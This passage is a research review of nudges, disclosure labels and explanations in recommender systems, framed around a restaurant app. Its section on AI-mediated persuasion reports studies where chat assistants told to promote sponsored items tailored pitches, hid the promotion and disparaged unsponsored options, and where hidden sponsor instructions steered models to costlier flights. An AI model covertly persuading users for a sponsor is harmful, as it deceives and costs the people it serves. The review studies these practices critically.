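The labels changed which books people chose, but not how many. People in the labelled group also opened more detail pages for books in their favourite genres, which had no labels. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* says the experiment showed that nudges reduced the time people spent in the app, when in fact it rose by more than 30%.

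However, among the 762 people who completed a questionnaire, those who had seen labels were less satisfied with their choices and with the app. They were also less inclined to use the app again or read the books they had picked, and less clear about why it had recommended those books. The differences were all below 5%, and average satisfaction stayed above 4 out of 5. They are still a warning sign, because both groups had the same kinds of books to choose from.

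The labels may have made the list seem less personal by drawing attention to books outside people's tastes. Some people may also have added books because of a label's endorsement and then doubted the choice. The questionnaire can't separate these explanations. About 100 people in the labelled group wrote comments, and none mentioned the labels, so users may not connect a nudge with any dissatisfaction it causes.

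It is debatable how much these nudges protected users. The researchers wanted to broaden people's reading, which only some users may want. They also invented the daily count of favourites, although the other labels were true. A restaurant app that made up such a number would exploit people's trust in other diners' opinions, even if it did so to send them to a better restaurant.

*Value-Based Nudging in News Recommender Systems* (Modre, Neidhardt and Nalis) tested two nudges against narrow news reading. For each of three topics (climate, migration and veganism), 117 participants saw four articles and chose one to read. Three of the articles were similar in tone and viewpoint, and the one in third place was always different. One group saw the different article with feedback about their previous reading habits. Another group saw it with a message about what other people do and a picture of joined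 hands, which presented reading widely as a social norm.

| Group | People | Choices of the different article | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 38 | 10 of 114 | 8.8% |
| Feedback | 48 | 21 of 144 | 14.6% |
| Social norm | 31 | 22 of 93 | 23.7% |

The social-norm message had a significant effect, but the feedback did not. People picking at random would have chosen the different article 25% of the time, so the message roughly cancelled their reluctance to choose it. The feedback may have had little effect because the researchers had no data on what participants usually read and could only comment on "hypothetical" behaviour.

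The groups were small, and the analysis treated each person's three choices as if they came from three different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The finding also conflicts with an earlier news study by Gena and colleagues, which had around 20,933 users, according to Jesse and Jannach. In that study, appeals to what most people think had no effect, but negative framing did. A restaurant app therefore can't assume that labelling B "popular with locals" will move people towards it.

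Highlighting carries a further risk in a system that learns from clicks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment on a platform's content moderation campaign for the social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect persisted after the campaign ended because the recommender had learned from the behaviour it produced. In the same way, if a badge gets many travellers to tap on B, the app may treat those taps as a preference for B's style of food and recommend more of it. To prevent this, an operator would need to record which taps followed a nudge and treat them differently in training.

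### Hiding an option or warning about it

Hiding and warning labels often appear together, as when a social network covers a doubtful post with a notice and a button to reveal it. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024), at Delft University of Technology and two other Dutch universities, tried this approach against confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that agrees with what one already thinks. *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* reports their two experiments, with 282 and 307 participants.

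Each participant had a clear opinion on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They saw 12 search results in random order, half of which agreed with their opinion. On some pages, four of the agreeing results were hidden behind a warning about confirmation bias. To see one, people had to press a button saying they were aware of the risk. As a check, other participants saw the same warnings on four randomly chosen results.

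In the first experiment, hiding results that agreed with people's views and adding a warning reduced the share of clicks on those results to 34%, compared with 58% on an ordinary page. People might have read the warning, thought about their bias and decided to look elsewhere, or they might have skipped the hidden results simply because opening them took an extra click.

The difference matters for anyone who wants to protect users without deciding for them. If reflection caused the change, people kept control and could ignore a warning that didn't apply to them. If the extra click caused it, the same method would work just as well for an operator with bad motives. An app could hide a good restaurant that pays no commission and count on most people never pressing the button.

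The second experiment separated the effects of reflection and effort by adding pages that showed the warning without hiding the result. If reflection was enough, a visible warning should reduce clicks on agreeing results but do little on the wrong ones. If effort was the cause, hiding should reduce clicks on any result, whether or not the warning made sense.

| What people saw | Clicks on agreeing results, first experiment | Second experiment |
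|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page | 58% | 53% |
| Agreeing results hidden, with warning | 34% | 34% |
| Agreeing results visible, with warning | – | 41% |
| Random results hidden, with warning | 55% | 56% |

Visible warnings produced more than half of the reduction that hiding did, which suggests many people can respond to a warning without being forced to make extra effort. Hiding also had its own effect. Across the targeted and random pages, 12% of clicks went to results with a warning when these were hidden, compared with 24% when they were visible. Four of the 12 results had warnings, so evenly spread clicks would have given 33%.

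Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people, because it reduced clicks even when the warning was misplaced, whereas a visible warning reduced them only when it was justified. The averages fit this conclusion, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it suggests. Because the researchers tested ten hypotheses, they required a p-value below 0.005 for each to limit false alarms. The test of whether hiding had a larger effect on randomly chosen results than on results that agreed with the user's view gave a p-value of 0.02, which does not meet that threshold.

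Among people shown hidden results, 56% never pressed the button to reveal them. The share was 68% among those who gave quick, intuitive answers to trick questions and 47% among more analytical people. Rieger and colleagues take this as a sign that many users ignored the warning, but someone who read it carefully and agreed with it would also not have pressed the button.

There is little evidence that people learned anything about themselves from the warnings. Participants who saw them were no better than the others at estimating how one-sided their clicks had been, and there was no measurable difference in how much their opinions changed. The first version of the warning also advised people to choose another result, so some may have followed that advice without much thought.

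The right amount of correction is also unclear. In the second experiment, people made 53% of their clicks on agreeing results when they saw the ordinary page, close to an even split. Hiding lowered that share to 34%, a larger imbalance in the opposite direction. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what share would be best, and that it probably depends on what the person already knows. A restaurant app that hides famous places to counter popularity bias has a similar problem, because some travellers would enjoy the famous place most.

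The experiments left out people in a hurry, who may need protection more than others and may be less likely to read a warning. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded 88 people who spent less than a minute on the page and 53 who clicked on nothing. Those who clicked on nothing were as likely to change their opinion as those who clicked, presumably because they had read the titles and summaries.

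The wording of a warning also affects whether it works. Jesse and Jannach describe a shopping study by Esposito and colleagues that tested ways to stop people from buying incompatible products. A basic warning had no effect, but an emotionally phrased one did. Giving more information also helped, while logos did not. A note that restaurant A is "40 minutes away" lets the traveller judge whether that matters, which is harder with a general warning about bias.

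### Tips, coaches and other boosts

After these experiments, the Delft group turned to boosts. *Searching for the Whole Truth* argues for replacing nudges that directly alter search behaviour with help that preserves autonomy. It proposes strengthening intellectual humility, the ability to recognise that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's knowledge limited. In *From Potential to Practice*, Rieger, Bredius and colleagues (2024) studied how three such boosts affected the searches of 299 people with strong opinions. They recommend building boosts into the search process and combining them with encouragement to search humbly.

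Boosts have so far done little in search experiments. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025), 200 people used a search engine to judge whether a news article was true. All the articles were misleading. Four of the five groups saw a tip at the top of the page, based on what had worked in earlier data: use your own words, read the first paragraph before searching, read all the results before writing a query, or make several searches.

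None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the sources that people's searches returned. Without a tip, 60% of people recognised the article as false. Between 51% and 57% did so with three of the four tips, and 78% with the fourth, which was to read all the results. That advice may deserve another test, but each group had only about 40 people and the researchers had not planned to compare these figures. Elsweiler and colleagues suspect that some participants felt confident in their own skills and dismissed the tips as unnecessary or patronising.

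A chat assistant can give more personal guidance than a tip. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built a "copilot" that asks questions and suggests ways to check sources but avoids giving the answer. They asked 261 people a medical question, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. One group saw ordinary search results. A second also saw an AI summary set up to give the wrong answer, and a third saw the same kind of summary alongside the copilot.

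| Page | Correct answers | Opened at least one search result |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| With misleading summary | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| With misleading summary and copilot | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The misleading summary clearly did harm. Bink and colleagues suggest that the copilot may have offset some of that harm, since the copilot group did not differ significantly from the group with search results only. But the copilot group still scored almost 14 points lower than the search-only group, and with fewer than 100 people in each group, its 9-point lead over the summary-only group could easily be due to chance.

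The copilot also took time away from searching. Nearly everyone with access to it used it, usually before searching, and the average conversation lasted three minutes. Afterwards, fewer than half opened any result. Across the experiment, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't, although careful people may be more likely both to open results and to answer correctly. Some participants liked being made to think, while others, including one who told the copilot "if i knew that i wouldnt need you", wanted an answer.

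A traveller who asks an app for dinner suggestions might react the same way if it replies with questions about how to compare restaurants. The coaching would have to be very short, or save the user some effort, to compete with a ready-made list.

Another approach is to help people test their own ideas instead of recommending an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared the two designs and found that people performed equally well with both, but recommendations lowered their threshold for saying "yes", so they accepted more cases. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference. Experts were better than novices at telling the cases apart, but recommendations lowered their threshold just as much.

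### Reading hotel reviews with reminders

The experiment closest to choosing a place is about hotel reviews. *CommSense* (Ouyang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows which topics the reviews cover, pairs positive and negative comments on the same subject, and provides a board for collecting evidence. It also reminds users when their reading becomes one-sided.

The tool compares the comments a user has marked as useful with all the comments on that topic, and shows a reminder if the share of positive or negative comments differs by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose 60% of the comments about a hotel's location are positive and 40% are negative, and a traveller marks five as useful, four of them negative. The traveller's negative share is 80%, which is 40 points above the overall share, so the tool suggests looking at positive comments. A second reminder appears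 when a user has seen 70% of the comments on a topic, and encourages them to sum up and move on to other topics.

In the main test, 24 people imagined travelling to a conference and assessed one hotel from 574 real comments. Half used the tool and half used a simpler page with filters and a notepad. The full set had 1.47 positive comments for every negative one. People with the tool read 1.44 for every negative one, while the others read 1.13, giving too much attention to complaints. The people with the tool also found the task less mentally demanding.

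Participants then rated one another's assessments for logic, completeness, depth of reflection and use of evidence, without knowing who wrote them. Assessments written with the tool averaged 5.77 out of 7, compared with 4.81 for the rest. These ratings don't show whether the tool led to better choices, because a well-argued assessment can still lead to a disappointing stay, and nobody in the experiment booked or stayed at the hotel. The participants came from a university and spent around 20 minutes on a single hotel, which is longer than most people would spend choosing a restaurant.

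The reminders are meant to give travellers a representative sample of opinion, which isn't always what they need. One participant worried about noise at night, such as barking dogs, while most comments about pet-friendly hotels are positive. A few complaints about barking may be more useful to that person than dozens of happy reviews from dog owners, and a reminder to read positive comments could be a distraction. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool's overview may give too little weight to minority views.

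### No evidence yet on regret

None of these experiments on books, news, web searches and hotels measured later regret. The closest measure comes from the book study, where people said soon after choosing whether they still intended to read what they had chosen. No user study seems to have tested a nudge designed to protect people from their own biases when they choose a restaurant, museum or other place to visit. The nudging research that Bellogín and colleagues cite in their review of place recommendation is about sustainable tourism.

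Researchers could fill this gap with the methods Mitas and Klijs used at the Dutch campgrounds, where they gave holidaymakers different tips, tracked their movements and sent them daily questionnaires. In a similar experiment, researchers could show one group the restaurants in order of rating, another the same list with B at the top, and a third the original list with journey times in large type. The next morning, everyone would rate the dinner and the journey. Diners who have never heard of B can't regret missing it, so the researchers would also need to describe the alternatives and ask everyone which one they would choose if they had the evening again.

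## Telling users how and why a recommendation was made

An app can also leave the restaurants in their usual order and tell the traveller about the recommendation. It might give a reason for suggesting A, describe how the ranking works, disclose who pays for the ranking, or offer a way to change it. Each message could prevent a different mistake, so an app that is honest about one of these things can still let the traveller make a mistake about another.

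### Four messages about the same list

Suppose the app adds commissions to its ranking with a weight of 0.6, as in the earlier example, so A comes first even though the app estimates that B suits this traveller better. The app could show any of these lines.

| Subject | What the traveller reads | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Why this item | "A serves seafood, which you often choose, and is rated 4.7." | Booking a highly rated place that serves the wrong food for tonight |
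| What the ranking optimises | "Ranked by your tastes and our earnings, ignoring journey time." | Assuming that the app has already taken the journey into account |
| Who pays | "A pays us 20% of your bill, and B pays 10%." | Treating first place as impartial advice |
| What you can change | "Tap here to rank without our earnings." | Accepting an order based on goals the traveller doesn't share |

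The reason given for A is true, but it would still be true if A paid no commission and came second. The line about commissions discloses a conflict of interest, but not whether it changed the order. The traveller would learn that B comes first without commissions only by using the control.

### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

Designers write explanations for several purposes, such as making a system understandable, winning trust, speeding up a choice or getting people to accept a suggestion. *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (2008) distinguishes effective explanations, which help people estimate correctly how much they will value an item, from persuasive ones, which raise their first rating of it regardless of what they think after trying it.

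This definition of effectiveness goes back to Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney, who tested explanations of book recommendations in 2005. Participants rated a book after seeing only the explanation. They then read the book's detail page on Amazon, which stood in for reading the book, and rated it again. The explanation's error is:

error = rating before trying the item − rating after trying it

Bilgic and Mooney found that people tended to overestimate a book (a positive error) when the explanation showed how readers with similar tastes had rated it. An engineer who counted only how many people accepted the recommendation would have thought this kind of explanation worked well.

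Suppose a glowing description of A leads the traveller to expect an evening worth 6 points, and the evening turns out to be worth 3. The error is +3. If a dull description of B leads someone to expect 3 points from an evening worth 6, the error is −3. The two errors average zero even though both descriptions misled people, so researchers also need to look at the size of the errors regardless of direction.

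Persuasion isn't always harmful. A description that raises the traveller's estimate of B from 3 to 6 is both persuasive and effective, because B is worth 6. In a live restaurant app, overselling would be easier to detect than underselling. Only people who visit a restaurant can give it a second rating, so the app could collect ratings from people disappointed by A but not from those who skipped B because they expected too little of it.

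Using a stand-in for the real experience is also riskier with places. Menus and reviews may show what the food is like, but reading them doesn't tire people the way a 40-minute journey can. An explanation could therefore pass the two-rating test on a screen even if it leaves out the journey that makes the evening disappointing.

People may not look for explanations when they need them most. In an online study of film recommendations, *Do Users Appreciate Explanations of Recommendations?* found that participants didn't always appreciate explanations. They wanted them when they were dissatisfied with the recommended items, and expected them to show how well an item met their preferences. A traveller who likes the look of A has little reason to tap "Why am I seeing this?", even if A is there because of a commission.

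### Whether people understand what a ranking is for

An honest description of the ranking helps only if users understand its terms. Many recommenders aim for novelty and diversity as well as relevance. Novelty is often measured by how few people have rated an item, and diversity is how much the items on a list differ from one another.

At the 2025 RecSys conference, Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska presented *How Do Users Perceive Recommender Systems' Objectives?*, a large user study on books and films. The standard measures of a system's objectives correlated with users' perceptions, but the match was "far from perfect". People also understood the objectives differently. For example, "more variety" in a restaurant app might mean different cuisines, while the traveller expects different neighbourhoods.

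People may also want something in principle but not choose it. Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto (2023), in *Looks Can Be Deceiving*, asked participants how much they cared about relevance, novelty and diversity, and compared their answers with the recommendations they accepted. Participants who said they were willing to try novel and diverse items did not always choose them.

Morewedge's distinction between revealed and normative preferences suggests that users' choices aren't always a better guide to what a control should do than what they ask for. Someone who asks for lesser-known places and then taps on a famous one may still want help finding lesser-known ones.

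### Controls that people can use

In *Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska tested four ways to set the three aims. The 121 participants saw six rounds of film recommendations, each with two lists of ten films. One list was based only on relevance, and the other also followed the participant's settings. Participants could adjust those settings after each round. The methods included sliders, buttons such as "slightly more", and distributing virtual coins among the aims.

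The fourth design looked the same as the ordinary sliders but silently gave relevance more weight than the user had set. The researchers added it because people in the earlier study had put so much weight on novelty and diversity. It was a reasonable experiment, but it shows that a slider can appear to work even when the system doesn't follow the user's setting.

Participants used the designs in similar ways but often had different opinions of them, and no design was clearly best. The films they chose from the list that followed their settings were, on average, predicted to suit them better and slightly less novel than the films on display. About 30 people tried each design, so the study could have missed small differences.

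The results give little evidence of whether people would look for such a control on their own, because the study took everyone to the settings page after every round. A hungry traveller would have to notice the button, suspect that the recommendations could be in a better order, and spend time adjusting the settings.

Some evidence suggests that controls are worthwhile when people do use them. Dokoupil and colleagues describe an earlier film study by Harper and colleagues in which participants could adjust how popular and how recent the recommended films were. Participants rated the adjusted lists more highly, and no single setting suited everyone. But they didn't find the controls easy to use; the buttons were labelled only "left" and "right".

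The travel prototype in *User Experience in Sustainable Tourism* had a similar problem. Its 13 testers liked the interactive design and found the system transparent, but they got too little guidance when they first set the weights themselves. Someone who has never visited the city may not know whether distance should count twice as much as crowding. They could more easily answer a concrete question, such as "Would you travel 30 minutes longer for a slightly better dinner?"

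Evidence is missing on how people use recommender controls on large platforms. In another study from the same RecSys session, Fabbri and Boratto examined the controls on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube through the companies' audit reports, risk assessments and compliance strategies. They argue that users should be able to choose between algorithms. Such documents can show which controls exist, but testing whether the controls protect anyone would also require data on which users find them, what those users change and whether they like the results.

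### "Sponsored" labels in a restaurant app

In the largest experiment on restaurants, labelling advertisements as "sponsored" increased calls to the advertised restaurants by 77%. Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, worked with Zomato, a restaurant search platform, and randomised about 200,000 users of its mobile app in 13 Asian cities. Some users saw advertisements for local restaurants with the label, and others saw the same advertisements in the same positions without it.

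Sahni and Nair explain this with the economist Phillip Nelson's idea that advertising can signal quality. A good restaurant gains more than a bad one from attracting a new customer, because that customer is more likely to come back. Advertising is therefore a better investment for good restaurants, and diners can reasonably take a paid listing as a sign that the owner expects them to return.

Several results fit this explanation. The label helped restaurants with few ratings more than those with many. Restaurants that advertised tended to have better ratings already, and were likely to receive higher ratings over the next two years than restaurants that didn't. With labels, users' choices moved towards better-rated restaurants. So disclosure may well have improved people's choices in this market, even though it made them more likely to choose an advertiser.

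It is harder to tell whether ad labels help travellers who will visit a restaurant only once. Labels had a larger effect on visits to a restaurant's page when people searched outside their usual city, presumably because they knew less about the restaurants there. But Nelson's argument depends on repeat customers. A restaurant near a tourist attraction can fill up with people who will never return, so its advertising may be a weaker sign of quality. Sahni and Nair also measured calls to restaurants rather than actual meals, and a higher average rating doesn't account for the journey an individual visitor has to make.

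Their companion paper, *Native Advertising, Sponsorship Disclosure and Consumer Deception* (2016), tested whether ordinary labels are clear enough. If a small label misleads people, they should behave differently when it is made prominent. The researchers compared standard labels ("Ad" or "Sponsored") with the same labels on a bold yellow background. The number of calls didn't differ measurably between the standard and prominent labels, or between the two wordings. There were more calls with standard labels than with none, which suggests that at least some people noticed the labels.

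Most of the extra calls came from people who saw the advertisement, kept looking and later clicked on the same restaurant's unpaid listing. This suggests that they considered the restaurant with some care rather than tapping on an advertisement by mistake.

Surveys are less reassuring. Sahni and Nair cite work by Franklyn and Hyman in which only 42% of participants in one survey and 36% in another understood the difference between sponsored and unsponsored search results. In a study by Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky, 27% of people thought that a reporter or editor had written an article labelled "sponsored content". These results are compatible with labels changing the average number of calls, since enough people may notice a label to change the average while many others misunderstand it. Sahni and Nair warn against generalising their findings to advertisements that are annoying, irrelevant or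 poorly labelled.

### Whether a generated reason is the real reason

A chat assistant's answer may contain no separate advertisement to label, because the same text recommends a restaurant, describes its rivals and gives the reasons for choosing between them.

A reason is faithful if it describes what produced the recommendation. A true reason can still be unfaithful. In the commission example, "A has excellent seafood" may be true, but B would come first if A and B paid the same commission, so the seafood doesn't explain why A is above B. An auditor can test a stated reason by changing one input at a time and checking whether the recommendation changes.

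Language models make it easy to add an explanation after a conventional recommender has picked an item, and many designs work this way. Changing the language model's instructions can then change the explanation without changing the recommendation. Oshchepkov and Tommasel compared four ways of instructing three language models to write such explanations in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*. They caution that more fluent or engaging text doesn't necessarily help users understand more.

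Bellogín and colleagues see promise in natural-language explanations for travel recommendations, because travellers could inspect and question the reasons for a suggestion. They add that the explanations must reflect how the suggestion was selected, not merely rationalise the result. The requirement is sensible, but a traveller who reads "a perfect match for your love of quiet places" cannot tell whether the explanation meets it.

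*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how far the reasons given for a recommendation can mislead users. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book, which the readers expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used a search page, while others talked to an AI assistant running on one of five leading models of early 2026. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it received five matching books, one of which the system had randomly marked as sponsored.

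The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
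| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Neither the chat format alone nor putting these books first made much difference, although order did matter in the hotel experiments. People chose sponsored books much more often when the model had instructions to persuade them.

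The system chose the sponsored books at random, so on average they could not have suited people better than the other matches. Yet the model instructed to persuade tailored its pitch to the reader 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the rest. When it said a book suited someone's taste, that may have been true, but sponsorship made the model more likely to say it.

The models also talked down books without a sponsor by adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. These two tactics were most strongly associated with participants choosing a sponsored book. The researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so they can't be sure the tactics caused the choices. Still, an assistant could promote restaurant A by calling B "fine if you want something simple", without exaggerating anything about A.

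### Why the labels did so little

The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The labels may still have had an effect, because the reported standard errors are consistent with anything from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran about two weeks apart, so differences between their participants could have affected the comparison. But more than half of the labelled group chose a sponsored book, so even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the persuasion in place.

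People may have noticed the labels even when detection scores were low. The survey asked whether they had perceived any bias or promotion, and someone could see a "Sponsored" label without concluding that the assistant's advice was biased. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label but didn't use it when judging the argument. A label on one book also doesn't show that the assistant has been unfairly lukewarm about another. Sometimes the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

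After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. They kept it about equally often in every group, which the researchers interpret as evidence that persuasion created real conviction. But the stakes were low, and between 61% and 70% of people took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40.

The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels all along. In the search group, it fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Few other studies have measured how people feel about a choice once they know what influenced it. Most people who had kept their book still did, but they could change their minds without losing anything, whereas a traveller who learns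 about the commission after dinner can't undo the choice.

Many travellers are already wary of AI. Bellogín and colleagues cite a Booking.com survey in which only 6% of respondents fully trusted AI and 91% had at least one concern. But more people named AI assistants as a trusted source (24%) than travel bloggers (19%) or social media influencers (14%). General caution does little to help travellers who can't tell which sentences to doubt.

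### Asking the assistant for a table

Users can sometimes protect themselves from sponsored recommendations by asking for a comparison table first. Wu and colleagues gave chat models hidden instructions that hinted at a sponsor, and most leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In a follow-up, *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) added a short request for a neutral table before the recommendation. The share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models and from 53.0% to zero across two OpenAI models.

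A table probably works because the model has to output both prices before it recommends anything. The traveller might ask the model to compare the restaurants by rating, journey time and price first, which would put A's journey time of 40 minutes next to B's 10.

These tests used models, with no human shoppers. The user also has to know that the request is worth making. The size of the problem depends on details of the set-up too. Maier and colleagues found three hidden faults in their own attempt to repeat the earlier work, and each had shifted a result by tens of percentage points. Users also can't tell from a table what the assistant left out of it. If the assistant left B off the shortlist, a perfectly neutral comparison of A and C would still send the traveller to the wrong restaurant.

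An app could answer with the table by default, so people wouldn't need to ask for it. This would change the choice architecture as well as disclose information, and it would give people facts about the restaurants instead of asking them to work out how a sponsor might have affected the advice.

### A proposal for travel apps

In their review of place recommendation, Bellogín and colleagues observe that tourists often can't judge the quality of a recommendation, so they fall back on popular places and reviews. To earn trust in less familiar suggestions, the researchers propose a broader kind of openness, in which a travel recommender tells users, through interface messages and explanations, that it is balancing competing goals. Users could then make more sensible decisions or opt out of a system they don't trust. Different kinds of tourists would need to be able to understand the information.

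Bellogín and colleagues also propose developing new ways to test whether a system serves the goals that travellers, businesses and other parties have set. Audit institutions could run these tests, and so could software that acts for the user and decides whether to rely on the recommender. They offer this as a direction for research and haven't tested a particular design.

There is demand for the basic idea, since most of Balakrishnan and Wörndl's participants wanted a recommender to disclose when it considers other parties' interests. The difficulty is in what the message would say. The commission example shows how an accurate message can mislead. Relevance accounts for 0.76 of A's score of 0.88, so the app could truthfully announce that "86% of this score reflects your tastes". Most people would conclude that commissions hardly matter. But the order depends on the differences between restaurants:

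- Difference in relevance: 0.76 − 0.80 = −0.04
- Difference due to commission: 0.6 × (0.20 − 0.10) = +0.06
- A's total lead over B: +0.02

Commissions contribute only 14% of A's score, yet they are the reason it comes first. Publishing the weight of 0.6 would be no clearer, because its effect depends on how much the restaurants differ on everything else. A more useful message would tell users the consequence: "B would be first if we ignored what restaurants pay us." This is short, names the alternative and requires no knowledge of scores. The same form would work for a city's goals, for example "We put this museum first because the other one is crowded today."

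The app would need to show this message beside the choice, because people who are content with a suggestion seldom look for an explanation. It would also need to show the message only when commissions had changed the list, because people might soon ignore one that appeared every time. But an operator that decides when to show the message could also withhold it when commissions had changed the list, and users would have no way of knowing.

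The effect of opting out depends on what replaces the recommendations. If the app falls back on sorting by average rating, B drops from second place to last. If the traveller leaves the app, they also lose its useful information, although the charger experiments showed that no recommendation can be better than a bad one. A more practical control would let the traveller turn off one goal at a time, so that they could remove commissions and keep the ranking by taste. Even then, B's advantage would depend on the app's estimate of relevance, which still ignores the journey.

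The operator also has a reason to make the control hard to find, because the platform earned 14% more with A first in the earlier calculation. A traveller can see whether a button exists but not whether it removes every effect of the commissions, as the silently adjusted film sliders show. An auditor with access to the system could run the same search with and without commissions and compare the two lists. The auditor would also have to check which restaurants the app removed before ranking, because no message beside A or B would reveal them.

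## Whether nudges work, and whether they still work when disclosed

An app could combine the two remedies by moving restaurant B to the top of the list and telling the traveller why it is there. This helps only if the new order changes what people choose and the message doesn't cancel that effect. Most of the evidence on both points comes from experiments on food, energy use, health and charity rather than on recommender systems.

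### The average effect

Researchers compare nudges using an effect size called d, the difference between the averages of the nudged and un-nudged groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

d = (average with nudge − average without nudge) / standard deviation

In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect size of d = 0.43. If the outcome follows a bell curve, about 67% of nudged people would score above the average of the un-nudged group, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect.

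Publication bias makes the published average too high, because studies that find an effect are published more often than studies that don't. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) re-analysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a method that averages over several ways of correcting for this bias. The overall effect fell to 0.04.

| Type of nudge | Example in a restaurant app | d, uncorrected | d, corrected | d, corrected, most precise result per study |
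|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A label with the journey time | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | A new order, or a pre-selected booking | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | A reminder of the user's own goal | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

For information and assistance nudges, the evidence favoured an average effect of zero. For structure nudges, the data fitted "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.43. After the correction, the evidence is therefore stronger for re-ranking and defaults than for labels and reminders, though still very uncertain.

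Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They emphasized the variation between studies more than these averages. If publication bias is severe, 95% of the effects would lie between −0.92 and 1.08, so some nudges would work extremely well and others would backfire badly. Some of that variation may come from publication bias. Szaszi and colleagues see no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges, with a few exceptions such as defaults.

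### Whether the average means anything

In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) objected to both the original average and the corrected ones. They looked up the largest and smallest effects on food choices in the data. The largest, a d of 3.08, came from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. The researcher behind that study told Simmons and his colleagues that it had not involved a nudge. The smallest, −0.24, came from an online study in which a menu listed its vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The average of the two effects is 1.42, which doesn't help someone designing a menu.

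A single odd study can also change an average substantially. Another post on the blog Data Colada discusses an estimate that nudges in academic papers change behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In one of those papers, shoppers chose organic bananas 76% of the time, up from 25%, when they learned that these cost the same as ordinary ones. Without that paper, the average drops to 6.4 points.

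Maier and his co-authors accepted part of the criticism. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, they wrote that in hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title, since some nudges may well work. They defended the average effect as the best guess for a nudge picked at random, and calculated that only 21.5% of the effects exceed 0.3 after correction.

The corrections also depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, 91% of the estimates are positive, but both re-analyses assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero has almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, so under this assumption the shortage of negative estimates implies that researchers left the failures unpublished. The same data could arise if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot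 and hardly any backfired. For positive effects alone, the blog estimates a corrected average of 0.37, with an uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.60. This shows that some nudges work, but a designer can't know in advance whether a new nudge will have a positive effect.

Later studies using different data have also mostly found small average effects. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses covering 6,327 randomised trials and more than 9 million people. The average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after it. The corrected average is small but clearly above zero, although it covers boosts and incentives as well as nudges.

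Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, re-analysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies of attempts to get people to do things like save energy, recycle and drive less. Correction reduced the average effect from 0.093 to zero. Only 11 of the estimates concerned nudges in the narrow sense, and their corrected average was 0.17, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.45. Hardaker and colleagues used a version of Maier and colleagues' method, and František Bartoš worked on both papers, so the two papers' findings are not fully independent. When they left out the part of the method that penalises small, imprecise studies, the evidence no longer favoured zero over a small effect.

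A small effect size (d) can still matter for a recommender, because few users act on any one item. In Greminger's data, moving a hotel to the top of the list raised its click rate by 1.82 percentage points. With an average click rate of 4.39%, the standard deviation is about 20.5 points, which gives a d of 1.82 / 20.5 = 0.09. A change that raises clicks by about 40% would therefore look negligible in a table of nudge effects. The randomised hotel lists are better evidence about re-ranking than an average that includes unrelated nudges such as bedtime reminders.

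### Bovens's conjecture

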